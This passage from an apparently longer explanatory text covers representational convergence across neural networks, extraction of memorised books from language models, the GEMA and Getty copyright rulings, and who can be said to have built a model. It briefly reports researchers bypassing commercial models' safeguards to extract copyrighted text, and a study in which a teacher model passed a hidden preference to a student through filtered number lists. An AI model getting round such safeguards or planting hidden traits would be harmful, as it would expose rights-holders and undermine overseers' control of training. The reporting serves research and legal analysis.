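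The average over all inputs is 1 if the lists are identical, and about k/n if the networks are unrelated, where n is the number of inputs. With k = 1, it is 0 for the two exclusive-or networks, because no case has the same nearest neighbour in both, even though the networks' outputs always agree. In the difference network, "both" and "neither" have identical hidden values, so each is the other's nearest neighbour. In the counting network, the two cases with one input on have identical hidden values instead.

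The score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are. Suppose one network places cat, dog, car and lorry at 0, 1, 10 and 12 on a line, and another places them at 0, 5, 11 and 13. Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the score is 1, even though the second network puts the dog almost as close to the car as to the cat. None of these measures shows whether later layers use the information, and a high score doesn't mean that any neuron in one network has a counterpart in the other.

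### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's theory of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares 78 vision models and reports that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations, while weak models' representations varied. Earlier researchers had joined the first layers of one vision network to the last layers of another that was trained on different photographs. The combined network still worked, with only a simple trained layer between the two parts.

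"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compares vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision models received the pictures and the language models received the captions. The paper then measures what fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means that all the neighbours match.

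"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three pressures to explain the trend towards similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should keep large models from finding needlessly elaborate ones. These arguments make convergence plausible, but more than one solution could remain, so separately trained models could still learn different representations.

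Their last step concerns what the models are converging on. They imagine a world of separate events, in which a picture or a sentence identifies each event exactly. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. In the best solution, the similarity of observations a and b is, apart from a constant:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If two events each occur in 10% of moments, they would coincide in 1% of moments by chance. If they actually coincide in 5%, the ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate is 5, and its natural logarithm is 1.61. The events coincide equally often whether they are described in words or shown in pictures, so a text model and an image model would end up with the same similarities between them.

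Real pictures and sentences do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and suggest that the information two kinds of data share may limit how similar the models can become. The mathematics also covers only one kind of learner. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) extends it to another kind, which predicts one internal representation from another. It proves that the solutions for two kinds of data are the same, up to a rotation, if the training pairs in both relate the same states of the world, a condition that captions and photographs meet only partly.

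### Translating between text models

Stronger evidence comes from models that all process text. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, which a search engine can use to find passages with similar meanings. Two such models usually produce lists with nothing obvious in common. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless trained a translator between two models' lists without showing it the same passage encoded by both.

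Researchers trained a network to translate between two models' embeddings, using a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other. The translations had to pass as real embeddings when checked by a second network trained to spot fakes, return to the original embeddings when translated back, and keep the same similarities to one another. This method can work only if the two models' embeddings form matching patterns.

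For new passages from the same source, the translation was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the models. When the researchers dropped any one of the three requirements, this rate fell to about zero for the pair of models they tested. The translations also kept enough meaning that, with some pairs of models, the researchers could recover information about up to 80% of a set of company emails from the translated embeddings alone.

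The method did much worse on medical records, where the right record came first only 1% of the time for two of the translations. It was also weaker with CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Most of the models were closely related, and some pairs were so similar that the right match came first without any translation. The experiment shows that text models with similar objectives can share a detailed geometry, but it doesn't show that all networks converge on one model of reality.

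### The 2026 re-examinations

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models can seem more alike than they are. First, when activations have many dimensions and there are few inputs, even unrelated activations look somewhat similar by measures such as CKA, and some of the models had eight times as many dimensions as there were pictures. Second, researchers usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

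The remedy is to shuffle the captions many times so that they no longer match the pictures, recalculate the best score each time, and find the level t that only about 5% of these scores exceed. If the original score is s, the corrected score is (s − t)/(1 − t), or 0 if s is below t. For example, if s is 0.30 and t is 0.20, the corrected score is 0.125.

After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. As language models became more able, they and the vision models increasingly placed the same inputs near each other, but the distances between inputs did not become more alike. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that covers only neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026)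 warns against treating this as simply a contrast between local and global structure, because the two kinds of measure also differ in what they compare.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbourhoods agree closely. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest ten are about 1% of the collection, so two models can agree just by grouping cars with cars. In a larger collection, the nearest match might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that handled the same kind of data still scored 0.35 to 0.62, so agreement was possible on the stricter test. When the researchers kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection as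 it grew, agreement between vision and language held steady.

Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the difference. Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models, but the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words. On ImageNet photographs, this agreement reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, which mostly measures broad structure. It reached only 51–58% when measured by RSA, which takes every distance into account.

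Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models did not continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced some of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between MMLU scores and similarity to a vision model was 0.66 with clean, detailed captions and 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. The correlation was still 0.59 when they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. They found no significant correlation for scores on mathematical problems, perhaps because photographs have little to do with mathematics.

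Herbst and colleagues' best vision and language pairs scored above 0.3, so 0.16 was not the upper limit. That is higher than some models trained specifically to match pictures with captions, but well below the score of about 0.5 for models trained on the same kind of data. They again used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, however, so the objection about fine detail still stands.

The broad agreement is therefore real, but its cause is less clear. A vision model and a language model may share no training files, but people photograph and write about many of the same things. Huh and colleagues add that developers favour similar designs, partly to suit the available hardware, and often aim for human-like behaviour. So similar representations could reflect human interests and habits as well as the structure of the world.

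A state that is active for dogs, and for foxes seen from a distance, might represent "dog" and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog or distant fox" and always be right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similarity measures cannot determine which of these the state represents. This holds even if two models match perfectly on those measures, so comparing what they represent also requires tests of use and error.

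### Neurons and dictionary items across training runs

Individual neurons match much less often than broad geometry does. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five copies of a GPT-2 model that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights. They ran the copies on 100 million tokens and looked for neurons that were active on the same inputs in each. To allow for chance, they subtracted the correlation they got after randomly mixing the neurons within a layer. The remaining correlation exceeded their threshold of 0.5 for 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or 1.3%. In a smaller GPT-2 model, about 4% of neurons exceeded it.

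The neurons that recurred usually had clear meanings. For instance, one was active just after a comma, and another in medical text. Two networks can divide the same information among their neurons differently, so the low percentage doesn't mean the rest of each model held different information. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that the share of recurring neurons rose during training to nearly 6%. It also reports that removing all the other neurons changed the models' predictions very little, and much less than removing the recurring ones. If this is right, the important neurons are largely the same in every run. That is hard to reconcile with the large share of neurons that inneratom-ai's smaller models needed for each token, although the models and the tests were different.

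Sparse autoencoders can't yet show whether separately trained models learn the same representations, because they find different features even when trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine autoencoders with different seeds on a small Pythia model. About 35% of the features in any one autoencoder had no match in the other eight, and many of these unmatched features had clear meanings. Autoencoders with larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features.

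Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the dictionary items that recur across autoencoders contribute most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable items matter little individually, but together they reflect structure that does recur. For example, if a model places the days of the week around a circle, two autoencoders could find the same plane but divide it along different directions. So the low overlap between dictionaries is evidence about how autoencoders divide up activations, and only weak evidence that separately trained models have different features.

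### The clock and the pizza

The clearest evidence that separately trained models can learn different algorithms comes from the kind of addition with remainders that Nanda and colleagues studied. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with 59 numbers. An ordinary transformer learned the method already described, adding angles around a circle, which they call the clock. When they fixed the attention so that it didn't depend on the input, the network learned a different method, which they call the pizza.

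The pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point midway between them. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction 15 degrees past twelve. Doubling that gives 30 degrees, which is one o'clock, the right answer for 10 + 3. In general, each possible answer c gets the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where a and b are the numbers and w is the angle of one step. The clock method uses only the second factor. The first is the distance of the midpoint from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. For 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, the midpoint is exactly at the centre, so it has no direction and the method can't tell the sums apart. The networks reduce such errors by using several circles with different step sizes.

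Zhong and colleagues used this difference as a test. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three, while the clock network got every sum right with three.

Other networks learned more complicated algorithms, or several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once. Small changes to the settings or starting values could change the algorithm, even with the same training set. Here, a designer's choice about attention affected which algorithm a network learned, although the designer had not chosen either algorithm.

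*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues instead that the clock and the pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining the groups leaves only one candidate. This is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders after several divisions.

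Whether the networks converge therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. The abstract account explains why both need several circles, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing whether it uses the clock or the pizza. The same may be true of language models. Induction heads turn up in many of them, which supports weak universality, but these are one simple kind of circuit, and researchers have traced too few others to say how often whole algorithms recur.

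### Good outputs from badly organised networks

In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues argued that a network can perform well and still have what they call a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network handles one thing in several disconnected pieces, and entangled if things that ought to be independent affect one another.

One study examined tiny networks that each draw one picture by taking a position and giving the colour there. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. The bred and trained networks produced nearly identical pictures but differed internally. Changing one parameter in the bred network for a skull could open or close the mouth, while similar changes in the trained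 network mostly distorted the picture.

Koepke and colleagues cite this work as evidence that networks can behave alike without sharing internal structure. It also gives reason for caution about similarity scores, since two large models could have closely matching representations that are both badly organised. But each of these networks produced only one picture, so it faced none of the pressure from varied tasks that Huh and colleagues' argument depends on. Kumar and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that large models have the same problem. One could test this by changing the parameters or activations behind a single concept in several language models and counting how many unrelated answers change.

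## What a model retains of its training data

Training data shape a model's representations, but the model also retains some of the data almost word for word. Some claims about authorship depend on whether a model has retained a text in this way, because a novelist whose book a model can reproduce has a different complaint from one whose book was only used to train it.

### Memorising a passage

A model has memorised a passage if it can recover the exact words from a prompt that does not give them away, and good guessing would not explain it. In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50, which is about 37 words. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated how likely this was instead of waiting for it to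 happen. They multiplied the probabilities the model gave to each token in turn:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if every token had a probability of 90%, p would be only about 0.5%. A passage counted as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token, and ordinary prose is rarely that predictable.

How much of a training text can be extracted from a model depends on the length of the prompt. Prompts of 50 tokens extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, while prompts of 800 tokens extracted nearly 80%. A failed attempt to extract a passage is therefore weak evidence that the model does not contain it.

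Learning a fact or a style is different from memorizing text. A model that has learned who wrote *Beloved* can say so in many ways, without having to match a sentence in its training data. A model can also retell a story that it can't recite word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1. The model continued the opening scene with the same characters and similar events, but in different words, so they counted none of it as extracted text.

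But a match with the training data doesn't always show memorisation. A chatbot will repeat a sentence on request whether or not it was in its training data, and many short phrases are easy to guess. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages the model wasn't trained on. The test counts how many of these untrained passages score at least as high as the training passage, much as the test for probes counted random networks.

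Researchers tested whether OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, could complete Wikipedia passages word for word, using 5,000 passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages exactly, compared with about 1.84% of the unseen ones. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one supposedly unseen passage it completed turned out to have been in the training data. Longer matches are rarer, but they are much better evidence that a passage was in the training data.

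### Books in open models

In the 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half the books at random and the rest deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who had sued Meta. They started a new test passage every ten characters, then measured how much of each book the extracted passages covered.

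For random passages from Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6%. But the extracted passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. The difference remains when p has to be higher:

| Model | *Harry Potter*, p at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, p at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, p at least 50% |
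|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, so having a book in the training data is not enough for a model to memorise it. Models tend to memorise popular books more, probably in part because other sources repeat their text, but Cooper and colleagues say the reasons are not fully understood. Newer Llama models usually memorised more than older ones of similar size. Designers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the data, but they do not choose which books a model will memorise and have to test the model to find out.

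As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on books published after the Llama models were trained. They extracted only copyright notices and well-known quotations, which the models could have learned elsewhere.

In the most extreme case, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of a whole 304-page *Harry Potter* book from its first few words. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical. Because the prompt was only a few words long, almost all of that text must have come from the model's parameters.

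### Memorised but out of reach

A language model can memorise a passage and still be very unlikely to generate it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues set a memorisation threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* by testing Llama 3.1 70B on a newer Dan Brown book that the model could not have seen. After they removed quotations from older works, no passage in the newer book had a probability above 10⁻²¹. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but they could expect to obtain only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage.

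A passage right at the threshold would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Whether such a passage is "in" the model depends on what "in" means, because the parameters carry a detectable trace of it but sampling would never produce it in practice. The 68.5% also depends on the comparison book. If Brown's newer novel had contained a more predictable passage, the threshold would have been higher and the share lower.

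### Books in commercial models

Researchers can choose how an open model generates text, whereas commercial models have safeguards against reciting copyrighted work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models on 13 books, supplying only a short piece of each book's opening. Two models continued the text when asked, but the researchers had to bypass the safeguards of the other two. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

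Researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude also produced nearly all of *1984*. Most attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The researchers recovered nothing from any of the four models for the romance novel *The Duchess War* or for a novel published after all four had been trained.

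These percentages cannot be used to rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each. A model that refuses to continue may still have memorised more. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers could sometimes get it to continue by trying again later.

Some higher figures are less reliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) gave three commercial and open models extra training, tested them on 81 books, and reported recovering up to 85–90% of a book. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that this measure pooled matches as short as five words from 100 replies to each prompt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which could have supplied many of the matching words. In 24 of the 243 results, the reported recovery was 20–51%, though no single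 reply matched more than 20 consecutive words of its passage.

Cooper accepts that the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, are real. The models had therefore memorised some text, but the study cannot show how much. Running the same procedure on books published after training would have shown how many of the short matches were due to chance or the summaries.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

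Extraction tests whether a model can reproduce a known text, while attribution tries to trace a model's answer back to the documents it came from. For models with public training data, such as OLMo, a tool called OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data.

A tool that looks for parts of a model's output in its training data can search trillions of tokens quickly by using an index of every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows. As with a dictionary, each check can rule out half of the remaining entries, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 checks. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an answer about Celine Dion contained several stretches of text that also appear in the training data, including part of a sentence about her birthplace.

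An exact match in the training data shows where the same words occur, but not that the model learned them there. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced it without seeing any particular one. A search for exact matches also misses documents that gave the model the same information in other words. We can learn little from a few matching phrases about how the model put together a translation or a chain of reasoning.

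Influence estimates ask a different question: how would the answer have changed if one document had counted slightly more in training? The classic formula is:

influence = −(slopes of the answer's loss) · H⁻¹ · (slopes of the document's loss)

The slopes are the same ones gradient descent uses. A negative result means giving the document more weight would lower the answer's loss and so make the answer more probable. H describes how the slopes of the training loss change as the parameters change. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it would contain 10¹⁸ numbers, and researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training reached a point where no small change to the parameters could lower the loss, which is rarely true of a large model.

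A simpler method, TracIn, doesn't use H. For each copy of the model saved during training, it multiplies each parameter's slope for the document by its slope for the answer, adds up the products and multiplies the total by the step size. Suppose a model has two parameters, with slopes of 2 and −1 for the document and 1 and 0.5 for the answer. With a step size of 0.01, one training step on the document would lower the answer's loss by about 0.01 × (2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5) = 0.015. The sum of these figures over the saved copies estimates the document's influence, though it leaves out whatever happened between them.

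These estimates can find documents that share no wording with the answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translates a paragraph about a dog and a frisbee into Chinese, and the influential text is about a singer's career, with each English sentence followed by a Chinese version. That text presumably helped the model learn to translate.

The direct way to test an estimate of a document's influence is to remove the document and retrain the model, but this takes far too much computation to do for every document. The result can also mislead. If 10,000 pages state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model would not know the fact if all of them were removed. Ablating one of two interchangeable parts of a network causes the same problem. Random differences between training runs can also hide a small effect.

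A designer with the full dataset can often find the source of a long, distinctive passage that a model has copied, but usually cannot tell which documents produced an ordinary answer. Barez and colleagues describe both kinds of attribution as still limited at scale. Outsiders cannot use either on a model whose training data are secret.

### GEMA v OpenAI and Getty v Stability AI

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model's parameters can be a copy of someone's work. In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple questions.

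The Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA on 11 November. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, and that it made no difference that the models stored them as probability values rather than as plain text. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court treated this storage as a reproduction separate from the lyrics that appeared in ChatGPT's answers.

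Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that part of the evidence was the very high probabilities, often close to 100%, that the models gave the tokens of the lyrics. If each of 50 tokens had a probability of 99%, the model would produce the whole passage about 60% of the time. OpenAI argued that German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court replied that a memorised lyric does not serve any further analysis and remains in the model as a copy.

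The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. Getty Images, a photo agency, dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country, because making the model's parameters in the UK would have infringed copyright. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not say the model stored its photographs.

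On 4 November the High Court rejected this argument. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that a model could count as an "article" under the law, but she found that this one was not an infringing copy. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she wrote that the parameters were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. Training had exposed the model to copies of the photographs, but the finished model did not store them.

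The two courts disagree less about the facts than their rulings suggest. The Munich judges had evidence that the model output lyrics, and the claimant in the English case did not allege that the model stored copies. *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, in Managing IP, notes that the English ruling covers models that were trained abroad and hold no copies in their parameters. Judging by the extraction evidence, Llama 3.1 70B would not meet the no-copies condition for *Harry Potter*. The Munich reasoning would be of little help to Kadrey, because hardly any of *Sandman Slim* can be recovered from the models tested.

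The English judgment's contrast between patterns and copies is harder to maintain in general, because a memorised passage is also a pattern learned in training, though a very specific one. Stable Diffusion had sometimes generated images with Getty's watermarks, and the court found limited trade mark infringement on that basis. A watermark that appeared on many photographs is not a copy of any one of them, but the model had evidently retained more than general information about how pictures look.

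On 31 July 2026, the Munich court again ruled largely for GEMA, in a case against the AI music company Suno over six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno denied copying the songs directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development. The court barred it from reproducing the songs or training on them without permission, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). The ruling was not final, and OpenAI's appeal was still under way.

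In December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the meaning of "infringing copy" a question on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (*Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, The National Archives). Getty argues that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). If so, a model could infringe copyright in the UK without having memorised anything, and extraction tests would not settle whether it did.

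## Who can be said to have built a model

The Munich and London cases were about particular lyrics and photographs. Some people make a broader claim, that the company that trained a model did not really build it. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Whoever builds a thing understands how it works.
2. The designers of a large neural network do not understand how it works.
3. So the designers did not build it.

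The conclusion follows from the premises. The claim that designers do not understand their models is also largely true if understanding means knowing the mechanism, though designers know the specification and can forecast average performance. The argument therefore depends on whether people must understand a thing to build it.

### What makers know

Giambattista Vico, the philosopher most associated with the idea that makers have special knowledge, wrote in 1710 that the true and the made are interchangeable. Daboin explains in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition* that "true" here means something like "intelligible to its maker". In Vico's view, God understands nature completely because he made and arranged all of its elements. People can similarly understand geometry because they define its points and lines. He thought they cannot understand their own minds this way because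 the mind does not make itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico* (2003) explains.

Floridi (2016), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, notes that philosophers have used the idea of maker's knowledge both to limit human knowledge (people can know only what they make) and to support it (people do know what they make). The limit does not support the argument about neural networks, because people who can know only what they make may still be ignorant of much of it.

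Vico's view of history does not support the argument either, because he thought that people can come to know what people have made, not that the makers already know it. In *The New Science* (1744), he says that people certainly made the world of nations, with its laws and customs, and can therefore know it. But he also says that its order arose without human planning and was "often contrary to what human beings have proposed". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico*, he thought that lawmakers who passed laws they found useful were unknowingly doing the work of divine providence. Working out how the earliest people thought took him more than twenty years of research.

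Floridi gives a more exact account of what makers know. Alice puts two spoons of sugar in Bob's coffee. Bob has to taste it or ask her to find out whether it is sweet, but Alice already knows because she sweetened it. Engineers similarly know that a model has 80 layers because they built it that way. But researchers had to run experiments to learn that one of a model's neurons responds to Colorado. Nobody had designed the neuron to do this, so even the model's developer would have had to find out as Bob did.

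Floridi also offers a way to identify the maker in a group. Someone announces a fact and rules out everyone who didn't already know it, then everyone who knows it only from observation. Anyone left is the maker. For the number of layers, the developer's engineers remain, but for the Colorado neuron nobody does. This result doesn't support the claim that nobody built the model, because the test only identifies who made a particular fact true. Alice, for example, made the coffee even if she doesn't know which chemicals give it its smell.

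In an earlier paper, *A Defence of Constructionism*, Floridi says that knowing something takes both the ability to build it and the ability to account for it. He would not need the second condition if everyone who could build a thing could also account for it. He is arguing against Plato, who held that a horseman knows reins and a bit better than the people who made them. Floridi's counterexample is a car that breaks down, since knowing how to drive it does not tell you how to repair it. He is right about cars, but users can discover things that makers do not know. GPT-3's developers themselves had to use the model to find out how well it picked up tasks from its prompt.

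### Brewing, breeding and aspirin

People have often made things without understanding how those things work, and they are still regarded as the makers. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur showed in the nineteenth century that living yeast ferments it. Breeders produced greyhounds and dachshunds without knowing about genes. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain until 1971.

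A brewer does not make the yeast, and a breeder starts with animals that can already grow and reproduce, so nature deserves much of the credit. A developer of a neural network starts with a program that people wrote and random numbers that do nothing useful, and so has a better claim than a breeder to have made the result. Developers have a weaker claim than Bayer in another respect, because Bayer's chemists knew the exact structure they wanted, while developers do not choose the values of a model's parameters.

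The examples suggest two ways to build something. One is to build by blueprint, which means someone decides in advance what each part will be and what it is for. IBM built its chess program Deep Blue largely this way. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the engineers could have said exactly what every number in Deep Blue meant. They worked out some of the values by analysing thousands of master games, but they had already decided what each value would stand for, such as the importance of a safe king.

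Developers of neural networks, like brewers, build by a controlled process. They choose the materials and the procedure, start and stop the process, and decide whether to keep the result, but the procedure determines the details.

Someone who builds a thing from a blueprint must understand it at least roughly in order to choose its parts, but someone who builds it through a controlled process needs to understand only the process. The argument from designers' limited understanding therefore shows that they did not build their models from blueprints, which they readily admit. It would show that they did not build them at all only if building a thing always required understanding it, and the examples of the brewer and the breeder show that it does not.

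### "Grown, not built"

Researchers often make the same distinction by comparing models to living things. Amodei credits the interpretability researcher Chris Olah with saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares a developer to someone who chooses a plant's species, waters it and puts up a trellis, but cannot predict its exact shape. Josh Batson, another researcher at Anthropic, makes the same comparison, according to TechSpot.

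Trott sees why people like the comparison with gardening. A gardener controls the soil, water and light but not the growth itself, yet we still say the gardener grows the plants. The comparison therefore allows for human makers, as a comparison with dark matter would not. His reservation is that it doesn't explain what engineers fail to understand, or why, and he would rather state that directly.

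The comparison also misleads about where the result comes from. A seed already contains the genes that make an oak an oak, and the gardener did not write them. An untrained network has no equivalent of those genes. Almost everything that distinguishes a trained model from its random starting values comes from the data and the objective, which developers choose. For Llama 3, for example, Meta tried different data mixes on small models and settled on roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% computer code and 8% text in other languages.

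Developers also intervene far more than the word "grown" suggests. Meta published a log of its work on OPT-175B, a 2022 model. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts over about two months. When the loss began to rise out of control, the engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model, reduced the step size and resumed training from there.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a model as an undocumented system "built by an inhuman optimizer". No person calculates the parameter updates, but the phrase could easily make a reader picture an alien engineer, when the optimiser is a short program that people wrote and anyone can read.

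### Writers, raters and earlier models

The developer can claim to have built a model because it chose the specification, ran the training and decided which version to release. This claim holds even though the developer relied on other people's work, including the transformer, which came from researchers at Google, and text from millions of writers. Builders nearly always use materials and inventions from elsewhere, and a shipyard that buys its steel still builds the ship. The claim also doesn't require any single employee to know everything about how the company made the model, just as no one at an aircraft manufacturer knows everything about how it makes an airliner.

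The writers of the training text also have a claim to have built a language model, since without them it would have nothing to learn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vico thought that the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* were the work of the Greek people, and that the Homer scholars imagined as their author had never existed. One could likewise say that a language model is the work of everyone who wrote its training text.

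The comparison with Homer fails in an important way, because the Greeks who told stories about Troy meant to tell those stories, while people who posted recipes online were not trying to make a language model and had no say in how the recipes were used. Most writers also contribute very little. A novel of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, or one part in 110 million of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. Writers' authorship of their texts matters, especially when a model has memorised one, but supplying training text is different from building a model.

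People who rank a model's answers have a stronger claim, because they know they are shaping a model. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People then preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The contractors helped to build the model, but they followed OpenAI's instructions, and OpenAI decided how to use their rankings.

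Some of the contributors are now models themselves. In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. If they have access to the teacher's probabilities, they can train the student to minimise

−(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …)

where each p is the teacher's probability for a possible next token and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "car" 0.1. Ordinary text would show only that the next word was "cat", while the teacher's probabilities also show that "dog" would have been a better guess than "car". A developer without access to the probabilities can simply train the student on text that the teacher wrote. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its model R1, and used them to retrain smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

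A teacher model can even pass on traits that nobody chose to include. In July 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists so that they contained only numbers, then used them to train a student, which was a copy of the original model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different original models.

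An earlier model can strongly influence a later one, and models also write much of the code that developers use for training. The usual reply is that these models are tools, and that people don't credit the machine used to make another machine or the compiler used to produce the next compiler. This reply is convincing as long as people make the main decisions, as in the distillation example, where people at DeepSeek decided which model would write the examples, which examples to keep and which models to retrain. It would be much less convincing if someone asked a model for a better successor and the model then chose the data, the architecture and the version to release, because that person would have commissioned the successor but could hardly be said to have designed it.

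### Nobody, or somebody hidden

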